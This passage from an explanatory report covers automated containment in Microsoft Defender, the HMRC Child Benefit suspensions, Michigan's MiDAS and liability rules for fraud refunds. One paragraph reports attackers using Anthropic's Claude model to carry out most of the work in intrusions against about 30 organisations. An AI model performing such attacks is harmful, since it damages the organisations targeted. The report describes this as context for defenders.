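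| Contain IP address | Protected devices refuse traffic from an unmanaged device's address | Traffic from other addresses |
| Isolate device | The machine blocks most of its own network traffic | Its link to security services |

Some servers need a more limited response than isolation. A domain controller, for example, checks sign-ins for a whole Windows network, so isolating it could lock everyone out. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) explains that Defender restricts only the functions an attacker is using on such a server and leaves essential ones running.

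These servers also have less routine activity, so an alert about one is more likely to be real. DorFenigshtein (2025), in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, describes how Defender combines weak signals on these servers with information about each server's role. Microsoft says this method stopped the attack several days earlier in 40% of the incidents where it led to action, and in another 40% it found attacks that Defender would previously have missed. The post doesn't give the number of incidents.

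### What the 99% confidence level covers

Microsoft defines confidence as a detector's precision and says it keeps this at 99% or higher for containment, based on production data. To meet that standard at Axelsson's imaginary site, a detector that caught both daily intrusions could raise at most one false alarm about every 50 days, or one in five million events.

Defender could reach 99% precision by acting only on the clearest cases and leaving the rest to analysts, so the figure doesn't measure how many attacks it misses. Microsoft also produced the figure itself, and decides which detections were real by combining machine-learning results, correlation between products and expert judgement. If the evidence that triggered a containment also helps to confirm it, some errors may go unnoticed. The overview doesn't give the number of actions behind the figure or show how precision varies between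 customers.

A customer would struggle to check it, because showing that an error rate is below 1% takes at least 299 cases without an error, by the calculation in the previous section. A company with two containments a month would need more than 12 years to collect them. Microsoft can pool cases from many customers, but the pooled average may not hold for a company whose own technicians use the same remote-control tools as attackers.

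Microsoft's figures for damage prevented have the same weakness. In 2023, the company claimed, based on internal data, that attack disruption had saved 91% of targeted devices from encryption attempts and had spared more than 6,500 devices since August of that year.

### Exclusions and reversals

Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains that customers can exempt chosen user accounts, groups of devices and IP addresses. The company advises against this because it weakens the protection. To switch the feature off completely, a customer has to open a support case and explain why.

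Defender's automation settings can mislead because, according to Microsoft, attack disruption can act without approval even at the "semi" levels, which require approval for some or all repairs. An administrator who wants to exempt a group of devices from attack disruption must choose "no automated response", which also turns off automated investigation for that group. On the ten-level scale from the first section, containment is at level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the human.

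To reverse an action, an operator opens the incident, selects the device or account, and releases or re-enables it. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes the same controls in a central list of actions. Prinos and Brush found that staff had to release contained users by hand in Microsoft's portal and could not automate this, so releasing many accounts may be slow.

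A company's own scripts can also reverse containment by accident. Some companies run a script that regularly checks whether every current employee has an active account. Microsoft warns that such a script could re-enable an account that Defender had disabled, while the attacker was still using it.

### Automatic isolation in 2026

In May 2026 Microsoft began a public trial of automatic device isolation in Defender. Defender could already contain a device automatically, but trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) points out that neighbouring machines enforced the containment. Those machines can refuse connections with an infected laptop, but they can't stop it from contacting an attacker's server on the internet. With isolation, the laptop blocks the traffic itself.

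Microsoft's trial of automatic device isolation covers workstations, the computers that staff use, but not servers. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, the isolation ends automatically after a set time. This limits the harm if a machine is isolated by mistake and nobody notices, but it could also reconnect an infected machine before anyone has cleaned it.

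Microsoft gives a timeline of one case, at the direct-selling company QNET:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Malicious code runs, and two detectors raise alerts |
| 09:25:02 | Defender decides to isolate the machine |
| 09:25:16 | Isolation starts |
| 09:25:28 | Isolation is complete |

Defender spent 102 of the 128 seconds reaching a decision and 26 carrying it out. The attacker's code was already running during that time, so isolation limited the damage but didn't prevent the infection. Microsoft saw no malicious activity afterwards. However, it chose this case to promote the feature, and nobody can know what an analyst would have achieved in the same time.

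### The search for independent tests

No independent study appears to have tested the 99% figure. The closest published work is a laboratory study by Prinos and Brush of Horizon3.ai, which sells automated attack testing. They ran the company's attack software against eight machines protected by Defender, with automatic investigation and response set to full automation, the default.

In early trials, Defender contained accounts, isolated machines and stopped the attacking software before it could produce useful data. Alerts from previous runs had built up and raised the machines' risk ratings, so the researchers had to clear them between runs to continue. The trials show that Defender can stop an automated attacker, but the built-up alerts made the situation unusually favourable. The test network also had no ordinary business on it, so the trials can't show how often Defender would contain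 an innocent employee.

Defender's automatic behaviour changed during the study, and customers can't see the reasoning behind each containment. If a company tests Defender in March, it may behave differently by June even if the company hasn't changed any settings.

Prinos and Brush also cite earlier tests of 11 commercial security products in four attack scenarios. Most of the products neither blocked nor recorded the majority of the attacks. These results are a good reason to ask any vendor for the share of attacks missed as well as the precision, though they don't measure today's Defender.

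### How one faulty rule fails everywhere

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that wrongly identified svchost.exe, a file essential to Windows, as a virus. On many computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, the antivirus program removed or disabled the file, and the machines lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. McAfee withdrew the update within hours and estimated that it had affected less than half a percent of its business customers. But technicians often had to repair the machines one at a time, because a computer without a network connection could not download the correction. Some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed non-urgent operations and stopped treating emergency patients who did not have traumatic injuries.

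A Defender update on 13 January 2023 did less harm. It introduced an error into a rule meant to stop dangerous macros, which are small programs inside Office documents. If a customer had set the rule to block, Defender deleted shortcuts from the desktop, taskbar and Start menu, but not the programs they opened. Microsoft corrected the rule the same day, but administrators had to run a script to recover the shortcuts or recreate them. The company does not appear to have published the number of computers affected.

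A faulty update can also cause damage without any false positive. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed its software and, by Microsoft's estimate, about 8.5 million Windows computers running it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but some organisations took days to recover because many machines needed repair by hand.

Human errors are usually scattered, since one analyst's mistake doesn't make her colleagues repeat it, but every copy of a rule makes the same mistake on the same file. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers and software wrongly disables an average of ten a day. If the errors are independent, the help desk can deal with them. If they come from one shared rule that fails every 1,000 days and disables every computer at once, the average is still ten a day, so an average precision figure would be the same in both cases.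 But at 15 minutes per repair, 20 technicians working eight-hour days would need more than three weeks of weekdays to restore all the computers.

A vendor can limit the damage by releasing an update to a few machines first. If the company's first group is 1% of its computers, a faulty rule disables 100 of them instead of 10,000. The other 9,900 have to wait for protection against a new attack. Longer stages give the vendor more time to find a faulty rule but extend that wait. Microsoft says it tests new detectors in audit mode, where they record what they would have done, and then deploys them gradually.

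Customers can use audit mode too. Prinos and Brush describe Microsoft's guidance to watch a new policy for 30 days and add exceptions for legitimate software before the policy blocks anything. This trial period would catch a benign trigger like the drop table if a sale occurred during it. It would not have caught the shortcut error for customers who had finished testing before the update, because the update changed a rule they were already using.

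### The case for speed

Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. The attackers usually try to reach many machines before they start encrypting, so the defender has only as long as they take to spread. CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to move from the first machine to another. The average time fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest from 51 seconds to 27. These figures cover only intrusions that CrowdStrike observed, and the company sells products that respond to intrusions.

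An analyst who opens an alarm within ten minutes can outpace the average attacker, but few centres can guarantee that response overnight. In a 2023 attack that Microsoft investigated, the attackers tried to encrypt devices about half an hour after their activity began, but Defender had already contained the account they were using. They tried again later that day with other stolen accounts, which Defender also contained. A team that approved each step by hand would have had to act in time on every attempt.

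AI may shorten the time available to contain an attack. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. It estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, often making several requests a second. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the model sometimes invented login details that did not work. The software that Prinos and Brush used completes an attack on their eight-machine network in roughly one to two hours without a human operator. That is no faster than a skilled criminal, but one person could run many such attacks at once.

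Even automatic containment can be too slow for the fastest attacks. A criminal who spreads in 27 seconds would have spread from QNET's machine well before Defender isolated it at 128 seconds. Containment would then have to extend to other machines, and measures that need no detection, such as limiting which computers can connect to each other, would become more valuable.

### When containment costs more than delay

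A hospital or factory may lose more from sudden containment than from a slower response. Correctly blocking a fraudulent payment harms only the fraudster, but isolating an infected hospital server still takes it away from doctors and patients.

The cost model needs a small change to include this. Let *D* be the average extra damage that a real attack does before an analyst can respond, and let *K* be the harm from disconnecting the machine before staff can prepare. If *K* is about the same whether or not the attack is real,

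isolate at once if *pD* > *K*

| Machine | *D* | *K* | Isolate if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $5,000 | $200 | 4% |
| Hospital server, attack stays on it | $30,000 | $50,000 | Never |
| Hospital server, attack could spread | $2,000,000 | $50,000 | 2.5% |

The amounts are invented, but they show that 99% confidence in an attack isn't enough to decide whether to disconnect the server. In the second row, the hospital should wait for a person even if the attack is certain. In the third, it should disconnect the server even on quite weak evidence. The hospital therefore needs to know how far an attack could spread and to have a way to keep treating patients without the server.

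Milder actions can reduce *K*. Containing a stolen account leaves the server running, and a factory may be able to cut the link to its office network while its machines keep working. Microsoft limits automatic isolation to workstations, which fits this reasoning because losing a laptop for an hour rarely endangers anyone. But the protection is weaker where an attacker could do the most damage. Microsoft (2026) describes an attacker at an educational institution with more than 2,000 devices who tried to spread ransomware through Group Policy, which administrators use to change settings on many Windows computers at once.

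### Attackers who want to trigger a block

Containment has two advantages over blocking a payment. An operator can usually reconnect a machine, but a merchant may never recover a lost sale. An isolated machine also preserves evidence, so investigators can find out whether isolating it was right, which is much harder with a refused payment. But intrusions are rarer and larger than card frauds, so a company has fewer cases to learn from and each error matters more.

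Someone who wants to disrupt a company may want its security software to block access, whereas a card thief has little reason to want a bank to block a payment. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, describes attackers who create strong signs of an intrusion so that automated defences disable the company's own access. A high confidence threshold may not help, because the attacker supplies the evidence needed to cross it. The vendor could even count the containment as correct in its figures, since an attacker was present.

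Enriquez recommends safeguards that depend on an account's privileges, and limits on what the whole system may do. One such limit would let software contain, say, 20 accounts in an hour before a person had to approve more. The number is hard to choose because a real ransomware attack can also involve many accounts, and a low limit would leave some of them under the attacker's control until a person responded. A company can also exempt an emergency administrator account from automatic containment so that staff can always get back in. That account becomes especially valuable to an attacker, so the company should keep it out of everyday use and have a person check every sign-in.

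## Stopping benefit payments before asking the claimant

An agency that suspects a family of wrongly claiming a benefit usually has time to ask questions before it stops paying, because each extra week of payments costs the state only a little more, whereas an intruder can spread through a network in minutes. In 2025 the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended Child Benefit for about 23,800 families before asking them, and roughly 14,400 turned out to be eligible.

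HMRC found these families by matching two sets of records, without machine learning. The case is still relevant because HMRC took a signal that was good enough to start an enquiry and used it to stop a payment.

### Matching claims with travel records

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK. After the first claim, HMRC may not hear from a family again until the child turns 16, so it can keep paying for years after the family emigrates. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC originally put the loss from such claims at £10 million to £30 million a year. Child Benefit fraud and error of all kinds costs about £270 million.

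The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, holds travel records that might show who has left the country. They come mainly from details that airlines send before a flight, so they include some passengers who never boarded. The Home Office warned HMRC that the records were not enough on their own to establish where someone lived.

HMRC ran a pilot between March and December 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then searched payroll tax records for signs that these claimants still had jobs in the UK, which ruled out 12% of them. Other checks ruled out another 2%. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656, asked them to prove that they lived in the UK, and found 61% of them ineligible.

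A rate of 61% is high for a search of this kind. HMRC's other Child Benefit enquiries find fraud or error about half the time, and the ineligible claimants made up only 1.1% of the original sample. But the pilot also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families. The 61% is much better evidence for sending a letter than for suspending payments immediately, which HMRC took it to support.

### What HMRC changed after the pilot

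The full scheme began in August 2025 and differed from the pilot in three ways. The most damaging was that HMRC moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff, but they were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.

HMRC also wrote a new form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It ran to 14 pages and 73 questions, and HMRC didn't test it on anyone first. The third change, extending the travel data from the previous 12 months to the previous five years, was an accident. It meant a family could come under suspicion for an absence that had ended before the child was born. HMRC noticed this only after the scheme had started.

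Staff agreed the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risks. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, later told MPs that his staff had thought moving the payroll check would make no material difference, according to the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026). But the check had cleared about one claimant in eight in the pilot, which suggested that moving it would make a difference.

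HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment themselves. That distinction may matter in law, but staff acted before the claimant could reply, and without the payroll check they had little evidence beyond the travel record.

HMRC also expanded the scheme before it could know how well the scheme was working. It opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks and then increased the pace every week. Claimants had a month to respond, so by the end of October HMRC had closed only about 3,000 of nearly 24,000 cases. It did not measure claimants' experience and realised something was wrong in mid-October, when more of them began to phone. In the week beginning 20 October it opened another 5,240 enquiries, the most of any week. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month.

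HMRC fixed the problems fairly quickly. It trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 families' payments by mid-November. It let other claimants confirm by phone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. It also apologised, backdated the missing payments and gave people four more weeks to reply.

### Why the reported error rate kept changing

In January 2026 Marks told MPs that 71% of the suspended families were eligible. By July the figure was about 61%. The table compares what HMRC first reported with the corrected series that Marks (2026) sent to the Treasury Committee in September.

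| Date | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, corrected | Ineligible, corrected | Open, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| End of February 2026 | 13,700 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

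Part of the difference was a recording mistake. HMRC had counted cases that it assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises an earlier letter from Marks.

The rest came from label delay. Eligible families replied quickly to get their money back, while HMRC usually decided that a family was ineligible only after a long silence. Using figures for 30 November, The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* accurately reported that HMRC had found only 4.3% of the suspended parents to be claiming wrongly, but that share was a poor guide to the final result. Marks expected it to settle between 30% and 50%, and it reached 39%.

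In the pilot, by contrast, the number of claimants counted as eligible rose. Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* includes an early government statement that 933 of the pilot's 3,656 claimants were eligible, 478 fewer than in the later count. Appeals probably explain most of the gap. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal, which would be about 380 families.

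The National Audit Office counted 9,010 ineligible families in April, while HMRC counted 9,500, because the Audit Office treated 507 reopened cases as undecided. Its press release says that "over 8000" eligible claimants lost payments. That figure seems to cover the 8,829 whom HMRC cleared through its enquiries, but not the 5,327 it cleared through payroll records. Both groups had their payments stopped, so the better total for April is 14,156.

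Even the 39% is uncertain, because HMRC presumes that people who never reply have left the country. Some of them may not have received the letter or may not have believed it. Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire with no passport, got a letter claiming that she had moved to Spain. She told The Detail that she dismissed it as a scam until her payment failed to arrive. HMRC has probably also counted some ineligible claimants as eligible, since a phone call is an easy test to pass.

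The missing payroll check caused only part of the damage. If HMRC had removed those 5,327 families at the start, it would have found 49% of the rest ineligible, compared with 61% in the pilot and 38% in the whole rollout by the National Audit Office's count. HMRC attributes the remaining gap with the pilot to the easier phone checks, though the five-year window may have contributed. More importantly, HMRC would still have stopped payments to at least 8,829 eligible families. Restoring the check would improve the selection, but to protect the people it can't clear, HMRC would have to ask claimants before stopping their payments.

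### Errors that fall on one group

HMRC opened enquiries into 826 families in Northern Ireland and found 744 of them eligible. The other 10% were ineligible, compared with about 40% elsewhere.

The travel data had a gap at the Irish border. A family might fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin airport and drive home. The Home Office recorded the departure but not the return, so a week's holiday looked like emigration. Families elsewhere in the UK had the same problem if they flew out and came back by ferry or train, but Dublin airport is particularly convenient for people in Northern Ireland.

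MPs asked why the pilot had missed this. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, estimated that it had included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few for the problem to be apparent. Those cases were about 3% of the pilot, too few to affect a national average but enough to count separately. Across the pilot, 46% of the matches that HMRC investigated proved eligible or dropped out at the payroll check. At that rate, 140 cases would include about 64 such families, while at the 90% found later they would include 126. Chance could not plausibly produce a difference that large, so a breakdown by region would probably have exposed the problem.

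A precision figure for the whole country can therefore be accurate even when almost every suspicion about one group is wrong. HMRC now excludes Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland from its checks, which is a more specific remedy than a higher threshold. It briefly excluded those who had gone elsewhere too, but included them again in April 2026 because they were ineligible about as often as other claimants.

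The payroll check also distributes errors unevenly, because it can clear employees but not people who are self-employed or living on benefits. The families left under suspicion are therefore disproportionately those without a regular wage, and some of them will be among the least able to manage without the money.

### Savings and what they leave out

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. That is about £6,300 for each ineligible family, or roughly three years of payments at the average family's rate. HMRC had hoped to save £128 million in the first year, but it opened fewer enquiries than planned and found fewer ineligible claims.

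HMRC had also forecast, from the pilot, a return of about £14 for every £1 spent over five years, based on £389 million of savings and £28 million of costs. The calculation includes some smaller compliance schemes. The government usually expects at least £3 for every £1, so the return could fall well below the forecast and still meet that standard. Marks now expects the savings to be lower than HMRC originally estimated, and HMRC has not yet calculated how much the repairs added to its costs.

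The return counts only what the government spends on counter-fraud work. It leaves out eligible families' lost income, the time they spend collecting bank statements and doctors' letters, and their distress. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the scheme between August 2025 and February 2026, nearly one for each family. The government pays for the staff time but not for the callers' time. By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. HMRC cites the low total as a sign that few claimants had a bad experience, but it is a weak measure of harm because compensation depended largely on making a complaint.

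The scheme would almost certainly still be worthwhile if the return included these costs. Even at £500 for each of the 14,400 eligible families, the harm would come to £7.2 million, far less than £60 million.

The answer is different for the decision to suspend payments first. The average family has 1.7 children and receives about £170 a month. If HMRC had given everyone a month's notice, it would have paid the 9,300 ineligible families about £1.6 million more, less anything it later recovered. That is under 3% of the estimated savings. Suspending first was therefore worth it only if the sudden loss of payments harmed each eligible family by less than about £110. In Northern Ireland, where nine in ten families were eligible, the limit was £19.

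The harm may have been that small for a well-off family, but this is hard to believe for a family that relies on the money for food, especially as many families waited weeks for their payments to resume. HMRC did not record the waiting times, so it can't give an average.

### Asking first

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 on new terms:

1. HMRC checks payroll records and other evidence before it contacts anyone.
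2. It writes to the remaining claimants, who have a month to reply while payments continue.
3. If a claimant doesn't reply, HMRC suspends the payments and allows another month.
4. Only then does it decide whether to end the claim, and the claimant can ask it to reconsider.

The new form has 15 questions and lets people explain that they never took the trip. HMRC asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, and since April claimants have been able to submit it online. The travel data now includes ferries and trains.

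The suspension in step 3 is still useful. Pearson's case suggests that a missed payment can get the attention of someone who has ignored a letter. By that stage the silence is also some evidence that the family has gone, though not strong evidence. Advice groups told HMRC that a month left little time to reply because its letters can take weeks to arrive.

At first HMRC opened only 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled each one. It raised the number to 100 in April and has since returned the scheme to normal operation. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, finding nearly half of those claimants ineligible. The apparent improvement on 39% may not last, because most of these cases are still open and the first rollout's early results were a poor guide to its final ones. HMRC also proposes to search a longer period of travel data, which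 it previously did unintentionally, with a safeguard for families whose absence came before their claim.

A benefits agency has more time to ask the claimant than a bank handling a Pix transfer has to ask its customer, because another month of Child Benefit is a small, known sum that the agency can try to reclaim, though this will be harder if the family really has moved abroad. The agency also knows the claimant's address and doesn't need an answer within half an hour.

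A Pix transfer goes through if nobody reviews it in time, whereas a family that never answers HMRC loses its payments. The family, rather than the institution, now has to act in time, which is a good reason to set a longer deadline.

If the agency asks questions before stopping payment, a criminal who has invented a family to collect a large first payment could take the money and disappear. The agency should hold that payment until it has checked the claim. HMRC already checks births, residency and immigration status before it pays a new claimant.

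### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Asking claimants first protects them only if the question reaches them and they have a fair chance to answer. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud and decide many cases without human review. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using after finding work. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud.

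The consequences were far harsher than a suspended payment, because claimants had to repay the benefits and a penalty of up to four times that amount, plus interest. Someone accused of taking $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest. The agency collected these debts from wages and tax refunds, and some people learned of the accusation only when the agency took the money.

The state later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. A wider review of about 40,000 found an error rate of 85%. Some of these claimants may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake, but the state penalized them for fraud. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by claimants whose money it had taken.

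In the wider review, 44% of the fraud findings in which staff played some part were also wrong. The comparison with 85% suggests that staff helped, though they may have handled different kinds of cases. An error rate of 44% is still too high to justify charging a fourfold penalty.

### Dutch officials and risk flags

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. A foreign nationality could raise an applicant's score. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that staff received no explanation for a high score, which left them little basis for disagreeing with it and made automation bias more likely. The authority stopped many families' benefits while it investigated, and demanded full repayment even when a parent had made a small error. Tens of thousands of families suffered,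 many of them falling deep into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The demands for full repayment came from how the authority and the courts interpreted the law, so a more accurate model would have reduced the number of families facing them but not the harm to each of those families.

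## Liability, the right to human review and appeal

The law affects bank customers as well as benefit claimants. It determines who pays when a bank misses a fraud, which gives the bank a reason to adjust its fraud-detection thresholds. It can also give a customer the right to have a person review an automated decision.

### How liability moves a threshold

The cost model includes the whole loss from a missed fraud, *L*, and the whole harm from a wrongful block, *F*. A bank that follows its own interest counts only the part it bears. If customers bear most fraud losses, the bank's *L* shrinks and it lets more fraud through. If customers bear most of the harm from wrongful blocks, its *F* shrinks and it blocks more honest payments.

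The table keeps the other figures from the running example: a $500 fraud, a $40 wrongful block and a $4 review.

| Share of the fraud loss that the paying bank bears | Single threshold | Review band |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 32.0% | 8.6% to 61.8% |
| 50% | 13.8% | 3.0% to 38.6% |
| 68% | 10.5% | 2.2% to 32.1% |
| 100% | 7.4% | 1.5% to 24.6% |

In the UK in 2023, banks that had signed a voluntary refund code returned 68% of what their customers lost to authorised push payment (APP) scams, and other firms returned 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026). Since October 2024, the paying bank has borne half of each compulsory refund.

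If the bank pays for all of the fraud but only $10 of the $40 harm from a wrongful block, its threshold for blocking falls from 7.4% to 2.0%. It would then block a payment with a 3% chance of fraud, preventing $15 of expected loss but causing almost $39 of expected harm, most of it to the customer. Refund rules make banks count more of the fraud loss, *L*, but not more of the harm from wrongful blocks, *F*.

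### The UK refund rule

UK banks must refund victims of these scams up to £85,000 per claim, and the paying and receiving banks split the cost equally. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The victim should normally get the money within five business days, and the bank may deduct up to £100. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who was not careful enough, but it can't use that reason, or make the deduction, if a vulnerability materially affected the customer's ability to protect herself. The rule excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

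The PSR commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the first year. The consultancy interviewed banks and others, and collected data from 23 firms that handle 95% of payments made through Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system. It found that the monthly value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, equivalent to a reduction of £73 million a year. Victims got back 65% of all confirmed losses, up from 54%.

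The rule changed incentives most for firms that had rarely paid refunds, and for all banks when they receive stolen money, since they had generally paid nothing in that role. One firm outside the voluntary code said its chief executive had ordered a review of fraud controls because of the new liability, and it then added new models, payment holds and closer checks on incoming money. For banks that had signed the code, the effect on outgoing payments is less obvious. According to the table, a bank that used to bear 68% of these losses and now bears half has slightly less reason to block a payment. Frontier Economics found that these banks mostly kept their existing practices, and that the clearest change was in how they checked incoming payments.

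It is uncertain how much of the 21% fall the rule caused, because it applied to every firm at once and there was no comparison group. The evaluators rely partly on the fact that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest. Rates of outgoing fraud fell by 43% to 88% at the five firms with the highest rates, while changes at the five lowest ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. But unusually high or low rates often move closer to the average in the next period anyway.

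Some criminals may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics puts the rule's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year after firms' extra costs. The range changes to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain when it accounts for the rise in international losses and a likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported. UK Finance objects that the method undercounts romance and investment scams, which victims can take months or years to recognise.

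According to more recent figures from the PSR (2026), victims received £249.6 million in 12 months, and in the first quarter of 2026 they got back 89% of the value of reimbursable claims. That percentage is higher than Frontier Economics' 65% mainly because it excludes losses that the rule doesn't cover. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the regulator plans a formal consultation on the rules in December 2026.

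### Whether banks now stop more honest payments

Firms probably do delay legitimate payments, but the number is unknown. In interviews, firms described more warnings, questions, delays and freezes, and one said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Frontier Economics asked about the effect on honest customers, but firms did not supply comparable figures for how often they held payments, how often those holds were wrong or how many legitimate payments they delayed.

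The indirect evidence on wrongful holds is mixed. The number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the year after the rule began, and the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, reported relatively few complaints about delays. Neither fact rules out a large rise in wrongful holds, because total payments can grow while banks stop a bigger share of them, and few people complain about a delay of an hour. One firm said that it held more payments at first but that fewer genuine payments now trigger its checks. Another worried about businesses that could not pay their staff on time.

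This gap matters because the estimated net benefit leaves out the harm to honest customers. If each wrongful block costs £30, roughly the figure in the running example, between 570,000 and 970,000 extra wrongful blocks a year would cancel the estimated benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Faster Payments carries more than five billion payments a year, so that is about one payment in every 5,000 to 9,000. Regulators could settle the question by requiring banks to report holds and their later outcomes the way they report refunds.

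### Liability in the United States and the European Union

Under US law, liability for a fraudulent transfer depends heavily on who sent the money. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone else makes it without the customer's permission and she gains nothing from it. The bank bears most of the loss if she reports it promptly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has applied this rule to cases where a thief tricks a customer into revealing her login details and then makes the transfer. If the thief instead persuades her to send the money herself, the transfer is authorised and she usually bears the loss.

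The refund rules therefore give a US bank a much stronger financial reason to stop account theft than to stop scams. If a $500 scam costs the bank only $50, perhaps because some victims close their accounts, its single threshold is 44%, compared with 7.4% if it had to refund everything. Banks may still protect customers from scams for other reasons.

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation falls between the two. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025, and national representatives considered the text on 22 April 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* (2026). Finologee, a software vendor, expected the regulation to be published in the second half of 2026 and most of its rules to apply 21 months after it enters into force. On that timetable, they would start in 2028.

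| | A thief makes the payment | A deceived customer makes the payment |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The bank generally refunds it | The two banks share a refund of up to £85,000 |
| United States | The bank refunds most of it if the customer reports it promptly | The customer usually bears the loss |
| EU, agreed text | The bank refunds it | The bank refunds it if the scammer posed as the customer's payment provider |

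To get the refund in the last row, the customer must report the fraud to the police and tell her bank, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. The receiving bank will also have to freeze payments it finds suspicious. Online platforms that know about fraudulent content and fail to remove it will have to compensate banks for the refunds they pay. Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) reports a further liability for scam losses if the bank lacked adequate fraud prevention. If a bank suspects that the customer is lying about an unauthorised payment, it may defer the refund for up to 15 business days but must explain why in writing, according to Freshfields.

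A fraud model usually can't detect whether a caller is posing as a bank employee or an investment adviser, although the difference may decide who pays, so the bank has to set its threshold using an average. If it expected to refund a third of $500 scams, its *L* would be $167 and its threshold 19%.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

Refunds compensate people for missed fraud. Someone whose account the bank has wrongly frozen needs a different kind of protection, and in the EU it comes mainly from data-protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions:

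- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The exception for decisions authorised by law is the most natural fit for a bank, because the GDPR's preamble lists fraud monitoring among the things a law may authorise. Consent is a poor basis for freezing an account, since few people would agree to it at the time and a fraudster could refuse.

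In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts without warning or human involvement between 2018 and 2022. Some of the drivers were suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber replied that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed such accounts permanently without human review. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed. If the decision stands, a bank could not safely assume that a freeze falls outside Article 22 because it is temporary. The authority's deputy chair stressed that the drivers had lost their income "from one moment to the next", and a bank customer who can't reach her wages is in a similar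 position.

### When a score is the decision

A company cannot always avoid Article 22 by having software produce only a score and leaving the decision to someone else. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without legal protection, because the bank might be unable to explain the score and the agency could say that it had decided nothing.

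A company that sells fraud scores may therefore need one of the three exceptions if a lender closes an account almost entirely because of the company's score. When a bank's staff follow the bank's own model, the bank has made the decision in any case, but the decision counts as solely automated unless the staff contributed enough to it.

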